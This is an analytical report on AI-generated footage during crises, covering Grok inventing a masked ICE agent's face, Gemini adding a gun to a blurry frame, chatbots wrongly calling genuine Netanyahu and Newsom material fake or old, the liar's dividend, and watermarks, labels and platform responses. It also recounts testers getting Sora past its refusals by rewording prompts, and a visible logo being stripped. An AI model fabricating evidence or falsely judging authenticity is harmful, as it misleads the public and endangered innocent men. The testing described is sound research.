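If raters agree about generated videos mainly because the flaws are obvious, that advantage should shrink as video models improve. There are already signs of this with images. Chrysidis and colleagues measured the share of AI-generated images that six systems detected in each half-year from early 2023 to late 2025. It fell over time for all six, including Gemma (82% to 62%), Grok (61% to 46%), and the specialized detector RINE (75% to 39%). The rate at which they wrongly flagged real images as generated stayed fairly steady, so the newer generated images were harder to detect.

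Notes on images may also indicate how notes on video will change, since convincing generated images became common first. Raters reached consensus for 30.5% of AI-generated images and 28.4% of miscaptioned ones, a difference of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for video. The advantage in notes rated helpful was also smaller for images, at 2.6 points compared with 10.3 for video.

That comparison is limited because it combines notes from several years and because images and videos differ in other ways. For example, a video gives viewers more chances to spot a mistake, such as a mole that moves or a hand that changes shape. A better test would track the monthly rate of consensus separately for clips from each generation of models.

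Fact-checkers can use other evidence when a fake has no visible flaws. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) relied on both visual glitches and an invisible watermark, and the watermark could have exposed the picture on its own. Better-looking pictures can also still contain factual errors. Summers points out that an aerial image supposedly showing Paris burning lacked both the Seine and the large park beside the Eiffel Tower. When a generated video showed the tower collapsing, webcams showed it standing.

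These alternatives work best for famous places and for files that still carry a watermark. They help less with the van clip because its first frame is a real photograph. The pharmacy and the street are correct, and few outsiders would know what else to look for. The resident's original photograph is excellent evidence against the clip, but it helps only if the resident sees the clip and speaks up.

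The replacements for visible errors may also persuade fewer raters. People on both sides of a political argument can see that a man in a clip has three legs. But they have to trust the company that runs a watermark test to accept its result, and they may have to trust police cameras to accept that no van moved at 9:40. Distrust of the police is one reason the crowd gathered in the port city, so a correction that relies on police evidence could be accurate and still not get the agreement it needs from raters on both sides.

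A high rate of consensus would not prove that the system still worked, because the rate counts only clips that users have written notes on. Suppose 1,000 generated clips circulate today, users write notes on 500, and raters reach consensus on 180. A year later another 1,000 circulate, but they are more realistic, so users recognize and write notes on only the 200 clumsiest. Raters reach consensus on 72. The rate is 36% in both years, but the number of clips with an agreed note has fallen by 60%.

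People will probably still agree easily about crude clips, pictures of landmarks, and cases where someone can produce the original. Agreeing about a well-made clip of an ordinary street will probably become harder, and many such clips may never get a note. To detect this change, researchers should first generate or identify a known set of clips, then count how many of those clips people challenge.

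## What happens to genuine footage

Some recordings from the port city are real. At 9:50 a resident posts twelve seconds of dark, shaky video in which two officers bend over a man on the ground. By 10:30 a neighbor has run one frame through an AI tool to see what the nearer officer is holding, and the tool has added a baton that the original footage doesn't show. Another neighbor has replied that the whole video is obviously AI, which may persuade people to ignore a man who needs help.

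### The agent's face in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, as she started to drive away from agents in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent wore a mask over the lower half of his face. Users on X uploaded frames from the footage and asked Grok to remove the mask, and Grok generated the hidden part of his face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions, including one in which the man smiled and others in which he held his phone differently.

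The name Steve Grove soon began to circulate with the image. The name's origin was unclear, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), but by the next morning strangers were turning their anger on at least two men of that name who had nothing to do with the shooting. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other owned a gun shop in Missouri, had never been to Minnesota, and resembled the man in the picture. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. News organizations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

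People also make mistakes like this without AI. Goldin (2026), in *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, found genuine photographs of a former wrestler and of a student poet circulating as pictures of Good, and an image of a man with a Nazi tattoo presented as the agent. Users also accused an innocent student after the Boston bombing, but they had compared him with photographs of a real suspect, whereas the face from Grok was invented.

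### Why a model cannot recover a hidden face

The camera recorded nothing of the agent's mouth and chin, and the visible half of the face narrows the possibilities only a little. An image model draws one of the many plausible versions, based on what usually goes with similar eyes and foreheads in its training pictures. It can produce a sharp picture even when the face is wrong.

Hany Farid, an image-forensics specialist, told Goldin that AI reconstruction of faces is not consistently reliable even in much better conditions. He thought no technique could recover the person's identity with half the face covered.

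Some kinds of enhancement recover real detail. Software can combine thirty slightly different frames of a license plate into a clearer image, because each frame captures something the others missed. Combining frames can't recover the part of a face that a mask covers in every frame.

A generated face will still resemble real people. If one man in 100,000 looks enough like it to convince a stranger, about 1,300 of the roughly 130 million adult men in the United States would match. Anyone who searches for the man in the picture can therefore expect to find someone who looks like him, and the resemblance is almost no evidence that this person was there.

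### The object in Alex Pretti's hand

On January 24, immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached them with a handgun. Videos from several angles show him holding a phone before agents tackled him, and authenticated footage shows an agent taking a gun from Pretti's belt holster.

An image then spread that seems to show Pretti holding a handgun in his right hand. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that a check for Google's invisible watermark showed someone had made or edited the image with Gemini. Briceño thinks a user may have asked the tool to "enhance" a screenshot. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) describes what appears to be the same picture. In it, a kneeling officer is missing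 his head and hands, and a man's boot looks like a lump of rock or ice. The general shapes match the real video, which is blurry at that moment.

When a model sharpens a small dark smear in someone's hand, it must draw some object there. In a scene full of armed officers, a gun may have been the most likely object. The tool invented an answer to the question that federal and local officials were arguing about. Other recordings of the same minutes contained the real answer, which is why footage from a second camera is far more useful than a sharpened copy of an unclear frame.

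People who disagreed about the shooting could use the same picture. Briceño examined it as false evidence that Pretti was holding a gun, while Full Fact examined it as a supposed photograph of agents killing him. A retired US general posted it without a caption, and a former British news presenter called it "deeply troubling".

A reader who learns only that a picture was made with AI may conclude that the event never happened, so a useful correction has to name the invented details and link to the original video.

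### Altering a picture to clarify it

Many people who shared these images probably wanted to find out what had happened. One Facebook post with the unmasked face asked readers to help identify the man and to call the Minneapolis police. The Department of Homeland Security would not name the agent, so users pieced together an answer themselves, as Shibutani's theory predicts. Some may have had worse motives. The Star Tribune suspected that a coordinated disinformation campaign was behind the attacks on its publisher.

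When a tool fills a gap in a picture, the invented part has the same texture and lighting as the rest, so the next viewer can't see where the gap was. People also fill gaps when they retell a story in words, as Allport and Postman found, but in ordinary conversation a listener can ask how they know.

### The liar's dividend

The neighbor who called the port city video AI mistook genuine footage for a fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described how people might exploit this kind of mistake. They called the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake the "liar's dividend." Such a denial becomes easier to believe once the public knows convincing fakes exist.

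Denying that footage is genuine can help the person it implicates, even if the denial convinces nobody in the end. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns trials at the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the audio. The claim may help the commander procedurally even if the judges reject it.

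The idea applies only if somebody is lying. A neighbor who sincerely but wrongly believes the port city video is artificial gains nothing from the mistake, though the officers in the video might.

How far a denial should change a viewer's mind depends on how readily the speaker would deny a real video. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the video of the injured man is genuine, which is odds of 4 to 1. The police union then calls it AI. Suppose also that the union would say this about 95% of fake videos:

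- If it would also say so about 90% of genuine ones, the odds become 4 × 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.8 to 1, and the probability falls only to 79%.
- If it would say so about just 10% of genuine ones, the odds become 4 × 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42 to 1, and the probability falls to 30%.

A union that denies everything can therefore profit only from viewers who think it is more honest than it is.

### Scandals in text and on video

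Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, a comparison group read no response.

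Two of the experiments presented the scandals both as text and as video. The table gives the politician's gain in support compared with staying silent, in standard deviations (a measure of how much participants' answers varied).

| Experiment | Politician's claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | No significant gain |
| February 2021 | Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | No significant gain |
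| November 2022 | Nobody can tell what is true | 0.24 | No significant gain |
| November 2022 | Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read about a scandal with no response from the politician said they would not support the politician. The false claims cut that to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. The same claims mostly failed when the scandal was on video, apparently because people found it hard to believe that what they had just watched was fake.

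The one exception came shortly after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. Participants had also become more familiar with deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% by late 2022. If familiarity was the cause, the protection that video gave in 2021 has probably weakened a good deal since.

Schiff and colleagues also found that, when a scandal was reported in text, the false claim won the politician more support than an apology did, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes, so part of the dividend may be much older than AI.

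A newer experiment did find a benefit from dismissing genuine video as fake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, followed by either a claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Participants who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership at 4.39 on a seven-point scale and the other's at 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

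However, an apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, which would lower anyone's rating. Grohmann and colleagues did not include a group in which the politician stayed silent, so the confession itself may explain part of the difference. Their analysis supports this, because the belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. The ratings of the clip itself are more worrying, because people who had read one politician's apology still rated his genuine video 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided".

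The situations in these experiments differ from a riot. The politicians had a known interest in denying the scandal, and participants could hold that against them. When a video from a riot shows an unnamed officer and an injured stranger, the person who calls it fake may be another resident with no obvious interest in denying it.

### Sleeping troops in Los Angeles

On June 9, 2025, during the immigration protests in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Chronicle published photographs of troops sleeping on a crowded floor. Governor Gavin Newsom posted two of them to criticize President Trump's deployment. X users replied that the pictures were from the American evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021.

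In *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, Tuquero (2025) traced the accusation to wrong answers from ChatGPT and Grok. An early reply to Newsom asked why the photos were so grainy and included a chatbot's analysis that placed them at Kabul airport, with a date and a military photo archive as the source. Tuquero found no such photos in the archive, and reverse image searches found no copies from before June 9.

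This case differs from the one Chesney and Citron had in mind because these users dismissed the photographs as old, not as AI-generated. That was a reasonable suspicion, since miscaptioned pictures are common. AI supplied a false source that looked precise enough to settle the matter. The woman who posted the analysis later found the pictures in the Chronicle and withdrew her claim, so she at least was mistaken rather than lying. Other people kept using the story against Newsom, and those who cared more about the attack than its accuracy did benefit from a form of the liar's dividend.

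### Netanyahu's proof of life

In the second week of the Iran war, a rumor spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. Iranian state media and pro-regime accounts promoted it, according to *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). On March 11, 2026, someone posted an apparently AI-generated video of a man resembling him lying on rubble. Netanyahu gave a press conference the next day, and users decided that a blurry frame of the footage showed six fingers on his hand. They had mistaken the edge of his palm for a finger, but Grok repeated the claim and called the extra finger a sign of AI.

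Netanyahu responded on March 15 with a video from a café, in which he joked about the rumor and held up both hands. Grok also labeled that video a deepfake, and users argued that his coffee should have spilled. In a video of him outdoors on March 16, people noticed a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that a Community Note cited the ring and labeled the footage fake. On March 17 he appeared with the American ambassador. According to NDTV's *Sorry. You Blew It*, Grok's reply to one user was that the clip did not show a real meeting, and its reply to another was that the clip was authentic.

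The evidence for the café video was strong:

- The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and its interior matched footage from 2025.
- Reuters verified the place and date, according to the AI Incident Database's *Grok Reportedly Misclassified Netanyahu Proof-of-Life Video as AI-Generated Deepfake*.
- Three expert teams recruited through the human rights organization WITNESS found no significant sign of AI manipulation.

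*A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) notes that one other analysis, which covered both the café and outdoor videos, gave mixed results.

Anyone who searches a real video for flaws will usually find some. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so if compression makes one frame in a thousand look odd, a patient skeptic will find about two. Tal Hagin, who teaches people to verify images, told Chowdhury that skeptics who lost the argument about the fingers moved to the next anomaly. Each new video from Netanyahu gave them more frames to search. Outside evidence, such as the café's photographs, avoided this problem because it didn't depend on how the video looked.

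Chowdhury concludes that people believed Netanyahu less as he produced more evidence, but the article doesn't measure belief. The conclusion may be true of the most vocal accounts. Tuquero reports that a monitoring company found the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17. That count presumably includes jokes and denials, and it covers days when people had other reasons to speculate, such as a canceled visit by American envoys.

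Iran's government stood to gain from doubt about the footage, so the liar's dividend partly explains what happened. It doesn't explain why thousands of users with nothing to gain counted fingers to check whether the video was generated. Some of them may have been unwilling to believe the footage of a man drinking coffee even though they would readily have believed in a body on the rubble.

### Macron and the unnamed images

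On October 21, 2026, four days after the worst of the French riots, President Emmanuel Macron told reporters in Doha that foreign leaders were exploiting the unrest for their own election campaigns. According to AFP's *マクロン氏、仏暴動を自らの選挙運動に利用する外国首脳を非難* (2026), he called their comments unacceptable and linked them to misinformation such as AI-generated videos. AFP interpreted his remarks as veiled criticism of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, who had blamed migrants and Islamists for the riots.

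ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) reports that Macron mentioned AI-generated images of scenes "that never actually happened in France". He did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

Macron had good grounds for his general point, since the generated picture of the elderly couple had already drawn millions of views. He does not seem to have called any genuine recording fake, and he did not deny that people had rioted and looted. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Macron warnt vor KI-Bildern und Manipulation durch ausländische Politiker* (2026) reports that he saw no direct foreign interference in the riots themselves. On this evidence, his remarks are not an example of the liar's dividend.

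Popular AI (2026) argues in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that an allegation of fakery that doesn't identify particular videos can cast doubt on more footage than the speaker intended. A government supporter who dislikes a genuine video of burning cars can now say that Macron warned about fakes. Macron also called the story of an invasion by migrants "completely false". He may well be right, but the fake images alone don't prove it.

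### Whether general doubt reduces rumor

If people come to suspect every clip, they might share fewer of them, because people are more likely to spread rumors they believe than ones they doubt. That should slow the spread of false clips. But doubt also leaves people unsure what happened, and under Allport and Postman's law, more ambiguity means more rumor.

Doubt about genuine footage can reduce how often people share it while increasing the number of posts about what happened. In an example with invented rates, 100 people see a genuine clip of a van. Of those who believe it, 20% share it. Of those who are unsure, 5% share it and 15% write their own post asking or guessing what happened.

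| | Little general doubt | Widespread doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who believe the clip | 60 | 30 |
| Viewers who are unsure | 40 | 70 |
| Posts sharing the clip | 14 | 9.5 |
| Posts asking or guessing | 6 | 10.5 |
| Total posts | 20 | 20 |

Doubt cuts sharing of the clip by about a third but leaves the total number of posts unchanged. The total would rise if more than 15% of unsure viewers wrote a post and fall if fewer did. Either way, there would be more guesses, and some could become new rumors. Doubt seems to have added to the rumors in the Netanyahu episode, since people who rejected the real videos still had to explain why the government would fake them.

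Community Notes provide some evidence of how often people raise the possibility of AI. Brookings searched them for terms related to AI, which appeared in about 1.5% of notes around the 2024 US election and in 7% to 8% during the two months before its analysis of the Iran war. More than 5,000 notes mentioned AI after that war began. The search included broad terms such as "bot". Many of the notes were surely right, so the rise reflects more fakes as well as more suspicion. The counts don't show how suspicion affected sharing.

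People may also doubt selectively. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, that an Israeli presenter posted in March 2024. It reports that only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, and that most people who distrusted the recording did so because the story around it clashed with their politics. If that is typical, more talk of AI may mainly give people another reason to reject what they already dislike, without making them better at rejecting fakes.

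Schiff and colleagues found that a single exposure to a false claim of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, though trust was already low. Months of such claims could have a different effect. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), points out that checking everything is exhausting and that not everyone can do it.

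When most footage is genuine, indiscriminate suspicion falls mainly on genuine footage. In the crisis-video test by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognized 60.3% of generated clips and wrongly called 22.8% of genuine ones generated. Suppose 1,000 genuine clips and 100 generated ones come out of the port city in one night, and residents judge them as well as the reviewers did. They will call about 228 genuine clips and 60 generated ones fake, so nearly four in five of their accusations will be wrong. With 1,000 of each, about 27% would be wrong. Residents might wrongly reject the resident's video of the injured man, and a neighbor who did so would see no reason to call an ambulance.

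## What model providers and platforms can do

Residents who judge footage by eye will reject some genuine recordings along with the fakes. Model providers and platforms have better information. The model provider had a record of the van clip before anyone watched it, and the platform received the file before showing it to anyone else. One or the other could have refused the clip, marked it, labeled it or slowed its spread.

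### Refusing to make a clip

When a model refuses to make false clips, it mainly reduces the number that need correcting. The best-known test of these refusals is now a year old. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They gave it 20 false claims that had circulated in the previous three weeks, and it produced realistic videos for 16 of them. It made 11 at the first attempt and the other five after the analysts reworded the refused prompts, for example by replacing "ICE agent" with "immigration official". They tried up to two new wordings for each refusal.

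The analysts left out six recent claims about named public officials because OpenAI's policy was to refuse requests for videos of public figures. If Sora had refused all six, it would have produced videos for 16 of 26 claims (62%) instead of 16 of 20 (80%). Its refusals were also hard to predict. It declined to show the National Guard pepper-spraying left-leaning protesters, yet people cited three Sora videos as proof that police had detained and pepper-sprayed antifa protesters, and those videos drew millions of views that month.

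Nobody can repeat the test because Sora has been discontinued. The app and website closed on April 26, 2026, five months before the model itself, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power, so the shutdown was not a safety measure.

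There seems to be no comparable public test of the models now on sale, but the crisis-video collection by Liang and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. It contains 16,056 clips made by nine models from 1,830 opening frames. If the researchers gave every frame to every model, the most they could have produced was 16,470 clips, so refusals could have blocked only a few percent of these scenes of war, disaster and public emergency. However, the researchers were recreating real events and did not ask for false claims.

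A more basic weakness of refusals is that false claims in a crisis are often new. NewsGuard's claims came from a database of known falsehoods, and a provider could in principle check prompts against such a list. The claim about the van would be too new to appear on any list at 9:35 on Friday evening. To stop the clip, a provider would have to refuse by type of scene, such as realistic violence on an identifiable street or an anchor reading the news. A limit on news broadcasts would have caught most of NewsGuard's videos, which showed an apparent anchor delivering the false claim, but not the van clip, which looks like a bystander's phone footage.

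Refusing whole types of scene also blocks filmmakers, satirists, police trainers and lawyers who want to reconstruct an event. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for realistic street violence in one evening, and ten of them mean to deceive. A filter that stops nine of those ten and one in ten of the others blocks 99 legitimate requests to prevent nine deceptive clips. That tradeoff may be reasonable during a riot, when one clip can reach millions of people, but it is hard to justify all year. Blocking only requests to turn a photograph of a real street into a violent scene would affect fewer legitimate users, since few screenwriters need to show a specific real place.

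### Marking what a model makes

Marking a clip as AI-generated helps people correct it while leaving it in circulation. The simplest mark is a visible logo. Fact-checkers identified several of the Ukrainian and Philippine clips this way, but viewers often overlook logos or don't know what they mean. The three pepper-spray videos spread with Sora's logo on them, and many users apparently still believed them. A logo is also easy to remove. Rubinson and Chomnalez erased Sora's with a free online tool in about four minutes, leaving only a slight blur.

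In a NewsGuard test from January, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT failed to identify videos from Sora, OpenAI's own video generator, as AI-generated 92.5% of the time when the videos had no Sora logo.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the file, and the main industry standard for it is C2PA, named after the coalition that maintains it. A generator that follows the standard attaches a statement of how and when it made the file, and signs it cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that C2PA gives evidence only about a file's history, not about the truth of what it shows. Genuine footage of a van in another country could carry a valid signature and still mislead people in the port city.

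Most commercial video models now attach some such record. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), a November study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined 605 purchased clips from 19 models and found metadata on the output of 18. Its purpose was to find out whether resellers secretly substitute cheaper models, but it also found that the records were fragile. Compressing a file again, or merely repackaging the same video in a new file, left the C2PA signatures unverifiable. The researchers tried this on no more than three clips per company, but the result is unsurprising, because the record is stored beside the picture and a program that copies only the picture leaves it behind. The van clip could lose its record the first time somebody captures it from a screen.

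An invisible watermark is harder to lose because the generator hides it in the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends using it with signed metadata, so that if someone strips the metadata, the watermark can still point back to it. It also warns that a skilled forger may be able to copy a watermark from one file into another. Someone could try to discredit the resident's genuine video of the injured man by adding an AI generator's watermark to it. Police and reporters should therefore treat a watermark as strong evidence but still check it against the first upload, and they can conclude very little from a missing watermark.

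Providers can also keep their own records, which nobody can strip from a clip. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard in 2025 that the company's internal search tools could trace a video to Sora with high accuracy. A provider with such a tool could tell the police press office within minutes whether its model had made the van clip. But OpenAI plans to permanently delete Sora users' data after any final export period ends. If the search tools depend on that data, they will stop working for clips that are still circulating, including those of the supposed surrender at Pokrovsk.

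Some researchers want marks to identify the user as well as the model. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding identifying information in generated content so that investigators can trace its maker after misuse. That might deter the person who made the van clip. It would also expose the nurse who uses a generated face to report what she has seen at the hospital, if her employer or a hostile government got the tracing key. A mark that identifies only the model carries much less of this risk.

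### Models that people run themselves

These measures work only when people use the model through a company's service. According to the proposal for tracing users, existing provenance schemes fail when people run open-source tools on their own machines. Someone who has downloaded a model can usually delete the step that adds a mark, and the developer can't refuse their prompts because it never receives them.

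Refusals and marks still have some effect when downloadable models exist. *MAGI-2 Preview* is too large for a home computer, and few angry people will rent servers to run it within ten minutes. Clips from downloadable models were also somewhat less convincing in the tests by Liang and colleagues, so a user who is refused and turns to one may make a clip that viewers find easier to doubt.

An organized campaign has time to prepare, so it can avoid these obstacles. As marking spreads, unmarked generated clips will increasingly come from people who took the trouble to remove the mark or never added one. Platforms that treat unmarked footage as genuine would then be most likely to misjudge clips from people determined to deceive.

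### Reading the marks at upload

A mark helps ordinary viewers only if a platform reads it and shows them a label. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether platforms do this. On September 21, they used ten AI tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, and 15 of the 17 files carried marks that free checking tools could find. They posted the files on four platforms and looked for automatic labels a day later.

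| Platform | Videos labeled | Images labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 6 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| TikTok | 6 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Not tested |
| X | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 20 of 32 | 16 of 27 |

All four platforms labeled the video from Google's Gemini, but only TikTok labeled the one from Kling. YouTube did not label a video made with Grok, and neither YouTube nor TikTok labeled the one from OpenAI. The files came from a single account in a short period, so the results might differ on another day. They look better than those of an earlier test this year by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram labeled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. The two tests used different tools, so only part of the difference may be real improvement.

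Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected existing posts about subjects such as floods and war at the end of August. In a sample of 400, they identified 43 deepfakes, a term that in their study covers any realistic generated or manipulated scene, including invented people. Only 14 carried a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true labeled share could easily be anywhere from a fifth to almost half. The researchers counted a post only when they saw clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes they found across the whole study had a median of 160,000 views.

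Labels are less reliable once a clip leaves the platform where it was posted. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original marks were gone, though the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read had survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. The clip of the flooded San Francisco street had lost its TikTok label by the time it appeared on X.

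Platforms could fix much of this with existing technology. Each could check for the watermarks that survive copying, keep the metadata it now discards, and write its own label into the file, as TikTok does. They could also put every label on the video itself. Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in a post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. A worried person scrolling through clips during a crisis is unlikely to open it.

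Better reading of marks should speed up correction, since a label can appear with the first view, hours before a typical Community Note. It also introduces a new kind of error, in which a platform labels a genuine recording as AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal an AI label on their own work. YouTube now takes a sensible middle course, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, by letting creators remove a label inferred by its own detection system but not one based on more reliable evidence. Being able to challenge a wrong label within minutes would help the resident who filmed the injured man far more than an appeal decided on Monday.

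### What a label should say

A label can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label. Participants reported how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

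The table gives the change in belief compared with an unlabeled post, in standard deviations.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Generated using artificial intelligence | 1 | −0.14 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | 1 | −0.27 |
| False, reviewed by fact-checkers | 1 | −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | 2 | −0.28 |
| Generated using artificial intelligence, and could mislead | 2 | −0.34 |

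These effects are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves a typical viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and a drop of 0.34 moves them to about the 37th. The labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. Someone can know a picture is artificial and still want to share it, perhaps because it is striking or they think it makes a fair point.

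A platform can label the origin of the van clip as soon as it reads a mark. It can't honestly call the claim false at 9:45, because nobody knows yet whether a van hit anyone. So in the first hour it can only use the origin label, which seems least likely to reduce sharing. A better label might be "Made with AI. Police have not confirmed any injuries." This separates the clip from the event and tells viewers what is still unknown. Wittenberg and colleagues did not test a label like this, and their experiments used still pictures and asked about intentions. A platform should therefore try the wording on real posts before relying on it.

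Labels about origin also reduce belief in true content. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which people trusted headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false, because they assumed that AI had invented the whole story. The disguised nurse would lose credibility in the same way. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people may also believe misleading AI content more when it has no label and other content does. If platforms label a third of deepfakes and each label lowers belief by 0.14, a rise of only 0.07 for the unlabeled two-thirds would cancel the benefit. Nobody knows whether the rise is that large in a real feed, but the possibility is a good reason to label most generated clips or to make clear that many have no label.

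In the experiments with fake confessions, the videos still had some influence on viewers even with a perfect label. Labels are therefore a poor substitute for keeping a false accusation from reaching millions of people.

### Slowing a clip in the feed

Platforms choose which posts to recommend, so they can show an unverified clip to fewer people without removing it. Even if this only delays views, it can help by giving more people a chance to see the clip with a correction attached. In the earlier estimate for AI-generated videos, a note could appear on at most 3% of views if half the remaining views occur in each three-hour period. If the platform slows the clip's spread so that the same share takes six hours, the figure rises to 10%.

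Faster notes would help more. If the first note came after one hour instead of 11.3 and raters agreed at once, it could reach about 29% of views even at the original speed. Beyond that point, speed makes little difference, because raters agree on a note for only about 36% of generated videos. X could try to speed up notes by showing raters posts about a crisis first. But raters might then judge posts before anyone had reliable information, and a wrong note on a genuine clip would add a false rumor that carries the platform's authority.

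A prompt before resharing is gentler. The platform might tell the father that nobody has confirmed the clip and ask whether he still wants to send it. The mathematical model of rumor gives an idea of how much this could achieve. In the original version, everyone who hears the rumor starts to spread it. Suppose instead that only a share p of them do, because the prompt stops the rest. Each person who hears still accounts for one successful telling, but only the share p go on to a failed one, so the share who never hear, x, becomes:

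x = e^(−(1 + p)(1 − x))

With p = 1, about 20% never hear the rumor, as before. If the prompt stops one person in five from sharing, p is 0.8 and about 27% never hear it. Stopping a fifth of the sharers therefore shrinks the audience by less than a tenth, from 80% of the population to 73%. The remaining sharers make up most of the difference because they take longer to run into people who already know the rumor. A prompt that stopped half of all sharers would work much better, leaving about 42% who never hear it.

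A prompt that tells people what remains unconfirmed would probably stop more of them from sharing a video than one that says only "this was made with AI", since labels about origin had little effect on sharing in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. Prompts restrict legitimate speech very little, because anyone can still share the video by pressing the button again. They do delay a mother warning others away from a street by a few seconds, and they won't appear on copies sent in private chats unless the messaging app uses them too.

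Platforms that build chatbots into their feeds should also stop them from telling users that fakes are real, as Mother Jones (2026) found Grok doing in the first days of the Iran war. Saying that a clip is unconfirmed, and linking to the earliest copy and any official statement, would be safer and usually more useful.

### Withholding payment

Some people post false footage for money. To discourage them, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on March 3, 2026, that users who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently after another violation. The rule does not stop anyone from sharing such videos, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) points out. According to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid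 creators*, this was the first time X required users to disclose AI content of any kind. X relies on Community Notes and on metadata from AI tools to find violations.

The payment rule's main attraction is that it restricts almost no speech, but it does not address most of the problem. It covers armed conflict, so it would not apply to the van clip or to the fakes about the French riots. In September, X was still labeling only three of the eight test videos that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. If the rule depends on the same detection, many clips will escape it until somebody writes a note.

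There is no good study of its effect, and the individual cases point in different directions. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* reports that X said it had found one person running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos, so the company was at least looking for such accounts. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes a paying account that posted a generated video of the Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's own request to label it. The post stayed up and passed two million views. Researchers quoted in that report also note that a vast number of people who post AI content on X are not in the revenue program, so a penalty on income does not affect them.

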